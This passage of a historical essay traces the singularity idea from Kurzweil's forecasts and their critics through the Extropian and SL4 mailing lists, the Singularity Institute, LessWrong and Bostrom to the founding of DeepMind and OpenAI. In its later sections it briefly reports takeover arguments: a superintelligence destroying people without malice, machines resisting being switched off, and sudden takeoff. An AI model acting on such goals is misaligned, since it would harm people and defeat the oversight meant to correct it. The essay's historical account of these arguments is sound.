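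Kurzweil extends the law back to the origin of life. One chart plots major events by how long ago they happened and how long it took for the next one to follow. The gaps range from two billion years, between the first life and the first cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He treats biology and technology as a single process in which each stage produces the tools for the next. In his scheme, human and machine intelligence merge in the stage after technology, and intelligence spreads through the universe in the final stage.

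The chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line on it implies that the gaps between events shrink to zero at whatever date the author counts back from. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the chart for this reason. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that extending the line into the future is invalid, and said that the line shows only that change has accelerated.

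### Dating the singularity

To turn the law into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2001 he predicted when people would be able to buy that much computing power, and when they would be able to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains. Each step in the table is a 100,000-fold improvement, or about 16.6 doublings.

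| From | To | Years | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 (2023) | One brain for one cent (2037) | 14 | 10 months |
| One brain for one cent (2037) | All human brains for $1,000 (2049) | 12 | 9 months |
| All human brains for $1,000 (2049) | All human brains for one cent (2059) | 10 | 7 months |

The first two steps together require 33 doublings in 26 years. If computing power per dollar kept doubling once a year, as it did in 2001, they would take 33 years and end in 2056. The forecast therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter.

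Kurzweil's forecast also depended on software, which he expected to come mainly from studying the brain. He thought the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and that better scans would lead to working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to then pass the Turing test, by conversing as well as a person, by 2029. He later made a more ambitious prediction for that year, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

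Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He picked that threshold on a smooth curve, so the date doesn't mark a distinct event. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a million times would have put the date ten years earlier.

In *The Reality Club* (2002), McCarthy raised the same objection to Kurzweil that he had raised to Moravec thirty years before. He agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he did not believe anyone could predict when. He thought it needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500.

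Another objection concerns Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress. He expected twenty years' worth of progress to take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth to take only seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that this pattern becomes absurd if it continues. If each twenty years' worth took half as long as the last, progress would become infinite after 28 years. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the first four periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The periods shrink more and more slowly, so their sum has no limit and progress never becomes infinite. The same rule gives about 14,800 years of progress over the century, or 20,460 if you count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end.

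### Modis and the missing ceiling

To support his chart of major events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe. The lists came from two articles by the physicist Theodore Modis, who points out in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that some of them were weak. One had reached Modis without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online, and the fifteenth was an average of thirteen others.

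Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, adds that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Milestones would therefore crowd towards the present in any century, even if change weren't accelerating. This bias is a serious problem for the chart that reaches back to the origin of life, but not for the chart of computer prices, since speed and cost can be measured.

His main objection is that all natural growth levels off. In the *logistic* model, which biologists use for animal populations, growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the room left below a ceiling. This produces an S-curve that looks exponential at first.

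| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the matching exponential is above the S-curve | Ceiling compared with the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 5% | 5% | 20 times |
| 13% | 15% | 8 times |
| 50% | 100% | 2 times |

A trend that has reached 1% of its ceiling differs from an exponential by only 1%, which ordinary noise in the data would hide. Kurzweil therefore can't rule out a ceiling by showing that an exponential fits well, and Modis can't find one by fitting curves to such early data.

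Modis tried to get around this with the "knee", the point at which Kurzweil says an exponential becomes explosive. In past American oil production, microchips and world population, Modis placed the knee between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. If computing is at its knee now, he reasoned, it can grow at most about 14-fold. But as Modis himself says, an exponential has no knee, and the apparent one moves when you change the scale of the graph. He could place it on a curve whose ceiling he knew or had assumed, but that doesn't reveal the ceiling of a curve that is still rising.

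Modis's forecasts for the internet show the danger of predicting where growth will stop. He wrote that the share of Americans online had already reached its ceiling of 72%, that the European Union would not rise much above 67%, and that the rest of the world would level off at 33% within ten years. American use has since risen well past 72%. Modis had allowed for a new wave of growth after about a decade of stagnation, but this makes his ceilings hard to test, because he can count any growth beyond them as the start of another S-curve. By allowing for new waves, he also concedes much of Kurzweil's case, which is that new S-curves follow old ones.

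In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he had made the same point about S-curves in his book, and that the number of internet users will obviously level off because the number of people does. He argues that the measure that matters is calculations per second per dollar, which had shown no slowdown. He estimates that it can grow at least a trillionfold, or about forty more doublings, before reaching physical limits. He also complains that Modis ignored about a hundred pages on software and treated intelligence as mere speed. That complaint has some force, because Modis had admitted in 2006 that he gave up on the book around page 150, and the chapter on software begins on page 143.

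Kurzweil is less convincing when he dismisses evidence about economic growth on the grounds that it doesn't concern information technology. He claims in his own book that the law applies to the size of the economy, and Modis was responding to one of the book's charts.

Kurzweil and Modis agree that every trend flattens eventually. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also says that Kurzweil knows his exponentials won't last for ever. Vinge pointed out in a short comment on Modis's chapter that it matters whether computing flattens before or after machines become more intelligent than people. He asked how much computing and what software that would take, and whether progress would get that far. Neither Modis's curves nor Kurzweil's can show how much computing or what software is needed.

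### From the web to the bestseller list

John Smart estimated in *What is the Singularity?* (February 2001) that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea, mostly on the web. Kurzweil was already reaching a wider public. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine profile, calls *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a best-seller and credits it with reviving the debate about machine intelligence.

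Because Kurzweil set the date at 2045, readers could work out how old they would be. Someone who was 40 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out will be 80, and Kurzweil will be 97. He told readers that they would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He had also written a health guide with the physician Terry Grossman, *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Readers only had to stay alive until the technology arrived, so the date mattered to them personally in a way that Vinge's forecast had not.

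Kurzweil also made the argument easy to follow by charting progress as straight lines, which readers could extend without knowing anything about AI. He placed comic dialogues with characters from the future between the charts, and told readers that technology would make nearly all of Harry Potter's magic real within a few decades. The documentary *Transcendent Man* and a film version of *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil co-directed, brought the story to people unlikely to read a 652-page book.

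Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute ran public conferences called the Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on the New York summit, where Kurzweil answered his critics and said that exponentially growing technologies would save the world if everything else was going wrong.

His talk at the following year's Summit led to a public row with the biologist PZ Myers. According to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, Myers had accused him of thinking that scientists could work out the brain from the genome alone. Kurzweil replied that Myers hadn't attended the talk and had relied on mistaken press reports. His argument was that the genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's basic design must be much simpler than the finished brain. The genome's size limits how complicated the design can be, but it doesn't show how to read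 it. A mass audience often heard such arguments second-hand, without the qualifications.

The idea also gained a business audience. In 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, where executives and others paid "quite handsomely" for courses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. The article, which is sceptical of his forecasting record, also mentions his very high speaking fees. Google hired him in 2012, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives his title there as "AI Visionary". He had become much more prominent since 2001. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan complains about an enormous and admiring article on him in the Sunday business section of *The New York Times*.

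### A schedule with a happy ending

Vinge had defined the singularity by its unpredictability, describing it as an opaque wall across the future. Kurzweil made it the last item on a timetable and thought it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past it. He filled much of his book with what he thought would follow. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to reverse ageing, extend human intelligence and create virtual worlds from inside the nervous system.

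Vinge did not expect superhuman machines to serve people, but Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with the machines and become superhuman themselves, leaving no separate species to fear. A magazine profile, *I Robot*, notes that some fellow futurists expected people to become the machines' pets or food, whereas Kurzweil thought the machines would honour people as their ancestors. His book quotes Good's passage on the last invention but, like Chalmers after him, omits the condition that the machine be docile.

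*The Singularity Is Near* calls the coming era neither utopian nor dystopian, and Kurzweil devotes a whole chapter to the risks of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. But his reassurance about superintelligence depends partly on how he defines "human". He expects the biological part of human intelligence to stay the same while the machine part at least doubles every year, so machines would soon do nearly all the thinking. He calls the result human because it grew out of human civilisation. Someone could accept this whole forecast and still fear that machines will displace people.

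Some people who expected superintelligence disliked what the word "singularity" had come to mean. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on LessWrong, says earlier writers had meant the arrival of machine superintelligence and Kurzweil's definition is vaguer. One commenter on the review applauds him for bringing such ideas into mainstream culture but says his writings and public persona were among the main reasons for not taking them seriously "for a long time". Fisher and Severini report that others who expected AI to transform society dropped the movement's language because Kurzweil's view of history seemed mystical to them. At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and the Summit to Singularity University, and a month later the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

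## How did mailing lists turn the idea into a movement?

The Singularity Institute, which gave up its name at the end of 2012, grew out of email lists. The oldest belonged to the Extropians, a group founded by Max More. He was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. In 1988 he and a friend, T. O. Morrow, printed 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, traces the group's social network to this magazine. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. *The Subculture* dates the group's formal organisation, the Extropy Institute, to 1990.

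Extropians wanted longer lives, better brains and much less government. Max More thought private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air, and the group's principles excluded socialists. The Observer sent a reporter to Los Angeles, and *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) describes members who had taken names such as Mark Plus and Jay Prime Positive, and a special handshake in which two people link hands and reach for the sky. The institute's headquarters was an office upstairs in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the email list. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers, many of whom may never have joined the institute.

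Some of the list's members later became well known. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, along with Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. The group was less united than these names suggest. People joined to argue, and the singularity was only one of their topics. In the group's list of frequently asked questions, part of which survives as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, "What is the Singularity?" is number 24, after questions on nanotechnology, freezing the dead and *uploading*, which means transferring a mind to a computer.

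### What a list could do that a book could not

Subscribers to the list talked to one another every day, whereas Kurzweil's readers might never meet another believer. The subscribers also developed their own vocabulary. More (2001) posted an update of a lexicon he had first compiled almost ten years earlier. "Deathism" meant accepting or glorifying death, and "disasterbation" meant fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they were or how to prevent them. The collective noun for Extropians was a "hubris". Most of the words came from the magazine, but subscribers kept them in use. Many of the words also carried a judgement, so a newcomer who adopted the term "deathism" also adopted the view that accepting death was wrong.

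Max More defined the singularity as a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. His definition combines Kurzweil's accelerating change with Vinge's event horizon, two ideas that Yudkowsky later separated. Combining them let people with quite different expectations use the same word.

Recruitment cost almost nothing. According to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), Americans paid $30 a year to belong to the institute, but anyone could join the email list by sending it a one-line message. Members could reach related groups with a single email. The night before the first Extropian conference, Whitaker invited the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against governments, to a party at a house in Cupertino, whether or not they were attending the conference (*(Fwd) PARTY*, 1994).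 So many new subscribers didn't know the group's doctrines that More posted them again in *The Extropian Principles* (1996).

The list also left a searchable record. Its surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Traffic was uneven, and in one quiet week 21 people sent 24 messages between them, according to figures forwarded by NetSurfer (1994) in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. Historians of ideas usually rely on what people published or later remembered, but here they can read arguments that the participants had no time to polish. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI risk was already there in 1996.

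The public archive of the Extropians' mailing list begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. Subscribers had agreed to keep earlier messages private, so the archive doesn't show how the Extropians first took up Vinge's idea or who persuaded whom.

### A pamphlet for the human race

In late 1996 Yudkowsky, a 17-year-old subscriber, tried to separate the singularity from everything else the Extropians believed. On 30 November, in *Extropian Form Letter* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he asked for help with an introductory text that any member could turn into an article. He thought the singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was a smaller idea, easier to grasp and remember. He called it a *meme*, Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that copies itself from mind to mind as a gene passes from body to body.

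His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He explained that "History Ends" would grab attention, the date would make the matter urgent, and the last clause would distinguish the idea from religious prophecies and tired warnings of doom, among which he counted the greenhouse effect. In his fifteen-point outline, he planned to start with the doubling of computer power, frighten readers with a "doomsday faction", and then reassure them with the prospect of uploading. Near the end, he would offer the singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life".

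When another subscriber raised doubts about the content, Yudkowsky replied, "We are not debating!" He wanted comments only on the order and choice of points. The sole goal, he wrote, was for the meme to "infect a majority of the human race" as soon as possible. He also told members to avoid the word "Extropian", because they were packaging the singularity and not "the cult phenomenon".

The outline began with the claim that computers double in power every two subjective years. Less than two weeks earlier, Hanson had told Yudkowsky on the same list that he still had to show this. Yudkowsky put it first anyway because he considered it the easiest argument to understand and an "attention-catcher".

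Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, thought this was a mistake. Sullivan said the strong idea of the singularity might be more cultish than Extropianism, and asked how peasants in Bangladesh would respond to the package. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering". Sullivan replied that the people most worth recruiting were also the most likely to think about what they read, and that they would trust the rest less if the opening argument looked silly to them.

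Each had a point about a different audience, as the mixed reception of Kurzweil's books later confirmed. Others on the list were also thinking about sales. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, told the thread that he was halfway through a popular book, *The Spike*, and hoped his shorter name for the singularity would catch on.

### Hanson's experiment

By 1998 Hanson was tired of conversations about the singularity that never stayed on one topic long enough to test it, so he organized a discussion of a single version, Vinge's. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including himself, Good, Moravec, Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and many regulars from the Extropians' mailing list. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list from 6 to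 20 September.

The liveliest dispute was over Vinge's event horizon, especially his claim that we would understand greater minds no better than goldfish understand us. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they could understand a great deal about more capable minds if someone explained it. Bostrom pointed out that if the future were unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which actions would help.

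Hal Finney, a programmer, took the comparison with animals literally and asked how well insects predict people. A butterfly has no concept of human society, but it treats any large animal as a possible threat, and this crude model keeps most people from catching it. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thoughts.

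The argument is a good answer to the claim that people can predict nothing at all, but it is a less reassuring guide to what they could predict. The butterfly's rule doesn't protect it when a farmer ploughs up its meadow. Natural selection also had millions of years to fit that rule to large animals, whereas nobody has had any experience of posthumans.

Vinge now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This was much weaker than the "opaque wall" of his 1993 paper. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff through networks of many small devices. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

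The participants also disagreed about speed. The Extropy Institute's president, More, had no doubt that AI would reach the human level, but he didn't expect it to leap far beyond that at once, because even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson added that a one-time improvement in thinkers' speed or intelligence would raise output once, but would not necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

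On 18 September Hanson returned to the argument from chip speeds. He noted that the number of people had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in power had not shrunk to match. Yudkowsky conceded the same day, and again in 2008, that the scenario did not describe "a plausible situation". In 1996 he had wanted to open a pamphlet for the whole human race with this scenario, but now he gave a different reason for expecting the singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he would need five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

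The science fiction writer David Brin compared the idea with older hopes. People had long tried to reach a higher state through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, he wrote, and in the last century some had tried to do it through knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freud's theories, eugenics, 1950s enthusiasm for nuclear power and the later campaign for space colonies. Believers often felt a kind of contempt for the society around them, and Brin suspected that this contempt appealed to bright people whom society had treated unkindly.

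Brin then said that he, too, thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. That is a reason to hope for a singularity, but it doesn't make one more probable, and Brin was giving in to a temptation he had himself described accurately. He also offered some evidence, that Western societies had never been better educated, but a better-educated society is still far from superhuman intelligence.

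Hanson conceded defeat on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific theory for others to test, but had found only the view that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Yudkowsky made the same point in a parody of the King James Bible, in which people see the singularity in terms of their own professions and are still debating it in the last verse. The mathematician finds it unknowable, the nanotechnologist sees total control of matter, and the economist expects another industrial revolution.

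Hanson was too pessimistic about the results, since Vinge had weakened one famous claim and Yudkowsky had stopped offering another as a serious forecast. But no one was obliged to share these corrections outside the list, and the more dramatic versions of the claims kept circulating without them.

### A list for people who would act

The debate also revealed that the president of the Extropy Institute did not expect a singularity in Vinge's sense, so anyone who wanted to bring one about needed a different group. Mark Plus had coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the idea. Yudkowsky asked him if he could use it for the group's members, and Plus agreed.

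On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians about a new list for Singularitarians, people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". His announcement gave the launch date as 11 April, which was a Sunday. The list's charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gives it as Sunday 11 March, which must be a slip. He said people had three complaints about the Extropians' list: it had too little talk of what to do now, too many poor messages, and nobody with the means to do anything.

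He therefore chose the members himself. Applicants had to send him their intended first message, a reason he should beg them to join, or a list of their skills and resources. He admitted that the standards weren't "fair" and said they would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of intelligence but little money, so he would require less dedication from "any random millionaire". He also hoped to attract AI researchers and science fiction authors. He expected the poorer enthusiasts to learn pragmatism from the wealthy members and to pass on some of their vision.

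Members used subject headings to organise the work: BUSI for business plans, TRIBE for events to bind the community, and MEME for popularising the singularity, including advice on interviews and data on people's reactions to the idea. They could hold a VOTE to establish what "Singularitarians believe", which required at least 80% support. When someone posted an article, another member could answer it and the author could respond. To continue, they had to move to the Extropians' list or wait a week and write a proper counter-article.

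Yudkowsky also barred members from discussing "whether a future is desirable in principle", or philosophy, ethics and morality in general. They could still briefly cite a moral principle against a specific proposal, or name one as worth popularising. He considered such questions legitimate but thought they belonged on the Extropians' list.

The rule had a practical case, since a working group can't keep reopening the question of its purpose. But it also meant that the people who intended to build a superintelligence couldn't discuss on their own list whether they should. Any consensus was also weaker evidence than it appeared. If one man admits members partly for their dedication to a goal and sends the philosophical objectors elsewhere, an 80% vote is little evidence that the goal is wise. Outsiders couldn't easily check the consensus either, because members had to treat messages as semi-confidential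 unless the sender had marked them as public.

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky set out the creed more fully in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). His revision from the following year defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, "and who works to that end", so believing that the singularity would come was no longer enough. Members could hold religious views about it but should keep quiet about them, since he expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public. They also had to want a singularity for everybody, which excluded anyone who planned to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind.

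He said openly that such principles were meant to hold the community together, give outsiders a simple summary, and "to some extent" shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Another list, SL4, soon followed. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they would startle people. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky explained that the list's members usually preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. Newcomers could learn the basics from the Extropians, who also lent SL4 their chat server.

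Some of the discussion was less advanced. In March 2000 the chief executive of a small software company recommended a telephone service to the list because it was about as competent as a high-school intern. But he was the sort of member Yudkowsky had been looking for, because he ran a business and was interested in machines that could think.

That spring Yudkowsky published a long design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", which he announced through the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He planned to turn Good's intelligence explosion into an engineering project by building a *seed AI*, a fairly simple program that could rewrite its own code and so make itself smarter and smarter. In July 2000 he and his backers incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to carry out the plan. Goertzel, writing two months later, says the institute came out of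 discussions on the Singularitarian list.

Maisonneuve (2010) describes the early institute as "essentially an email list called SL4", whose small number of subscribers were transhumanists, Extropians and a few AI researchers. Unlike a book, a mailing list could have an effect without a publisher or an existing audience. Yudkowsky had neither a degree nor a laboratory, but fifteen months after announcing the Singularitarian list he had a legal organisation that could accept donations.

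The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission "essentially completed". The email list continued on a new server, and Yudkowsky and Hanson moved on to the blogs that LessWrong grew out of.

### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky had argued for haste on moral grounds. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes an early outburst in which he said he had "had it with crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age". If a superintelligence could end all of these, every year of delay meant more suffering, and if it was bound to be good, there was no reason to slow down.

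He had believed that it was bound to be good because he was sure that a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical, and that its ethics would look to people like kindness and love. Within about a year of founding the institute, he had lost confidence in the second belief. In the revised *Principles* of April 2001, he still calls the link between intelligence and ethics "probably true" but marks the kindness "unknown". He reasoned that every superintelligence would serve some set of goals, and that people might have no special place in them. It might then break people up "into spare atoms" without bearing them any ill will.

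His answer was *Friendly AI*, which means designing a machine's goals so that it treats people well. Later in 2001 the institute published his treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*. The 1999 charter had made speed the aim and left ethics to another list, but now somebody had to solve an ethical and technical problem before the machine could be switched on safely.

Bostrom had already argued, in his comment for Hanson's debate seven months before the charter, that it was a mistake to think a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier goal. He wrote that a superintelligence could try to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought this unlikely, since nobody would want to build such a machine, but he allowed that its makers might give it the wrong values by accident. Yudkowsky took part in the same debate, but the list he later launched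 did not allow discussion of the question.

In 2001 he had only partly changed his mind. He wrote that if superintelligences did destroy humanity, they might be right to, and that he refused to hope for any paradise that went against "the ultimate good". He still defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to create greater-than-human intelligence. But the worry spread through the institute. By 2010, Maisonneuve reported, whenever somebody came up with an alarming new scenario, one of the institute's fellows would say something like, "Oh, now I'm really beginning to worry."

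## How did the idea pass from blogs into AI companies, and did it help to create what it predicted?

Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, the year the Extropy Institute closed. Its official subject was how people fool themselves, but several of its writers came from the old mailing lists. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney and Sandberg among the blog's early contributors, along with academic economists such as Justin Wolfers. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts there and hoped that people who learned to reason better would find it easier to take superintelligence seriously.

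The blog suited this purpose better than SL4 had. A newcomer could follow a link to a post about a common mistake in reasoning and read dozens more before seeing AI mentioned. By then the reader trusted the writer on other subjects.

### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about how an intelligence explosion would unfold. People call it the "foom" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in a machine's intelligence. Both expected machines to eventually outdo people at nearly everything, but they disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

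Yudkowsky thought a "seed AI", one able to improve its own design, could far surpass human intelligence within weeks or even hours. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. A seed AI would also use its gains in intelligence to get better at improving itself, which evolution never did with the brains it produced. A small team might start this process with one key insight, and its rivals would have no time to copy it.

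Hanson argued from economic history, estimating that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore expected a dramatic change too, but spread across much of the economy. He saw innovation as thousands of small improvements that firms buy from one another, copy, or gain by hiring each other's staff, so he thought a lone project that had to make everything itself would fall behind those that traded. He also expected *brain emulations*, software copies of particular human brains, to arrive before anyone worked out how to write an AI from scratch.

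The dispute mattered to anyone thinking of founding an AI company. If Yudkowsky was right, the first project to succeed would decide what happened to everyone, so worried people should make sure that somebody careful got there first. Hanson expected the first project to be one competitor among many, constrained by laws, markets and rivals.

So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's in that the leading companies are close together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Hanson was wrong to expect brain emulation first, since AI has advanced a long way and nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky predicted a sudden takeoff once AI does AI research by itself, which it does not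 yet do.

### LessWrong and the loss of a word

Someone registered the address lesswrong.com on 10 December 2008, while the debate was still going on. Yudkowsky opened the site in February 2009, starting it with his old posts. Readers could write their own posts and vote others up or down. The forum later became the idea's main home, but readers were initially asked in a notice not to mention the singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April, so that those topics wouldn't take over.

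From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky also published, chapter by chapter, a Harry Potter story whose hero reasons like a LessWrong reader. When his institute asked nearly all its donors of more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the institute, four named the story. One embarrassment for LessWrong was "Roko's basilisk", a 2010 thought experiment about a vengeful future AI. In the mid-2010s users who downvoted their opponents en masse caused trouble on the site, and writers such as Scott Alexander had blogs elsewhere. A revival began in 2016, and a rebuilt site opened for public testing in September 2017.

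After the sale to Singularity University, the Singularity Institute changed its name in January 2013, partly so that people could tell the two organisations apart. The old name had also made it harder to attract mathematicians to the institute's problems, because it suggested Kurzweil's charts and his promise of very long life, neither of which the institute relied on.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a form that professors and executives could cite. Bostrom, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, complained early in the book that "singularity" had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations", and he used Good's "intelligence explosion" instead. The book argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Bostrom also agreed with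 much of Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. He thought that a slow takeoff was unlikely and that one project might gain a decisive lead over the world.

Fisher and Severini classify Bostrom as a "weak transformationalist", someone who thinks a transformation is likely but not guaranteed. He had written in 2009 that it would come only if technological trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that writers like him gave up the movement's language more than its assumptions. They are clearly right about the central claim, because the runaway rise in intelligence survived intact. But Bostrom left out Kurzweil's fixed date, law of history and happy ending, the parts critics had found easiest to attack.

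Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and a few months later gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the renamed institute $500,000, despite "strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". It also gave over $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the same community. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was building the technology.

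### How DeepMind found its money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Of the three, Legg had the closest ties to the mailing lists. He had worked for Goertzel and suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book Goertzel was editing. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century". In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled telling investors that the company would first solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

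DeepMind's first big investor was Peter Thiel, who had also funded Yudkowsky's institute. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that Hassabis approached Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the two first met at the singularity conference in the same city. In his account, Hassabis talked to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess, and waited until the next day, at Thiel's house, to make his real pitch. Both accounts could be true, and in both the founders reached Thiel through Yudkowsky's circle.

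Thiel and his fund invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. Mallaby says they got half the company because nobody else was "crazy enough" to back an AI start-up whose first product was more than a decade away. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another backer of the AI safety cause, invested later. A comment in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently by Tallinn himself, says his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

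Musk became involved out of fear. He told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this danger, and he invested soon afterwards to be closer to the technology.

According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel had stopped putting in more money by late 2012 because the field had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $650 million. The founders had insisted on an outside ethics board and a ban on military use. Facebook offered them more money personally but refused the conditions. The ethics board first met in August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office.

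### Two more companies founded out of worry

In July 2015 Musk and Larry Page, then head of Google, quarrelled at Musk's birthday party. Page expected people to merge with machines and the best kind of intelligence to win. When Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species over digital life. According to Fortune (2026), Musk told a jury in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because of this insult. He explained that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

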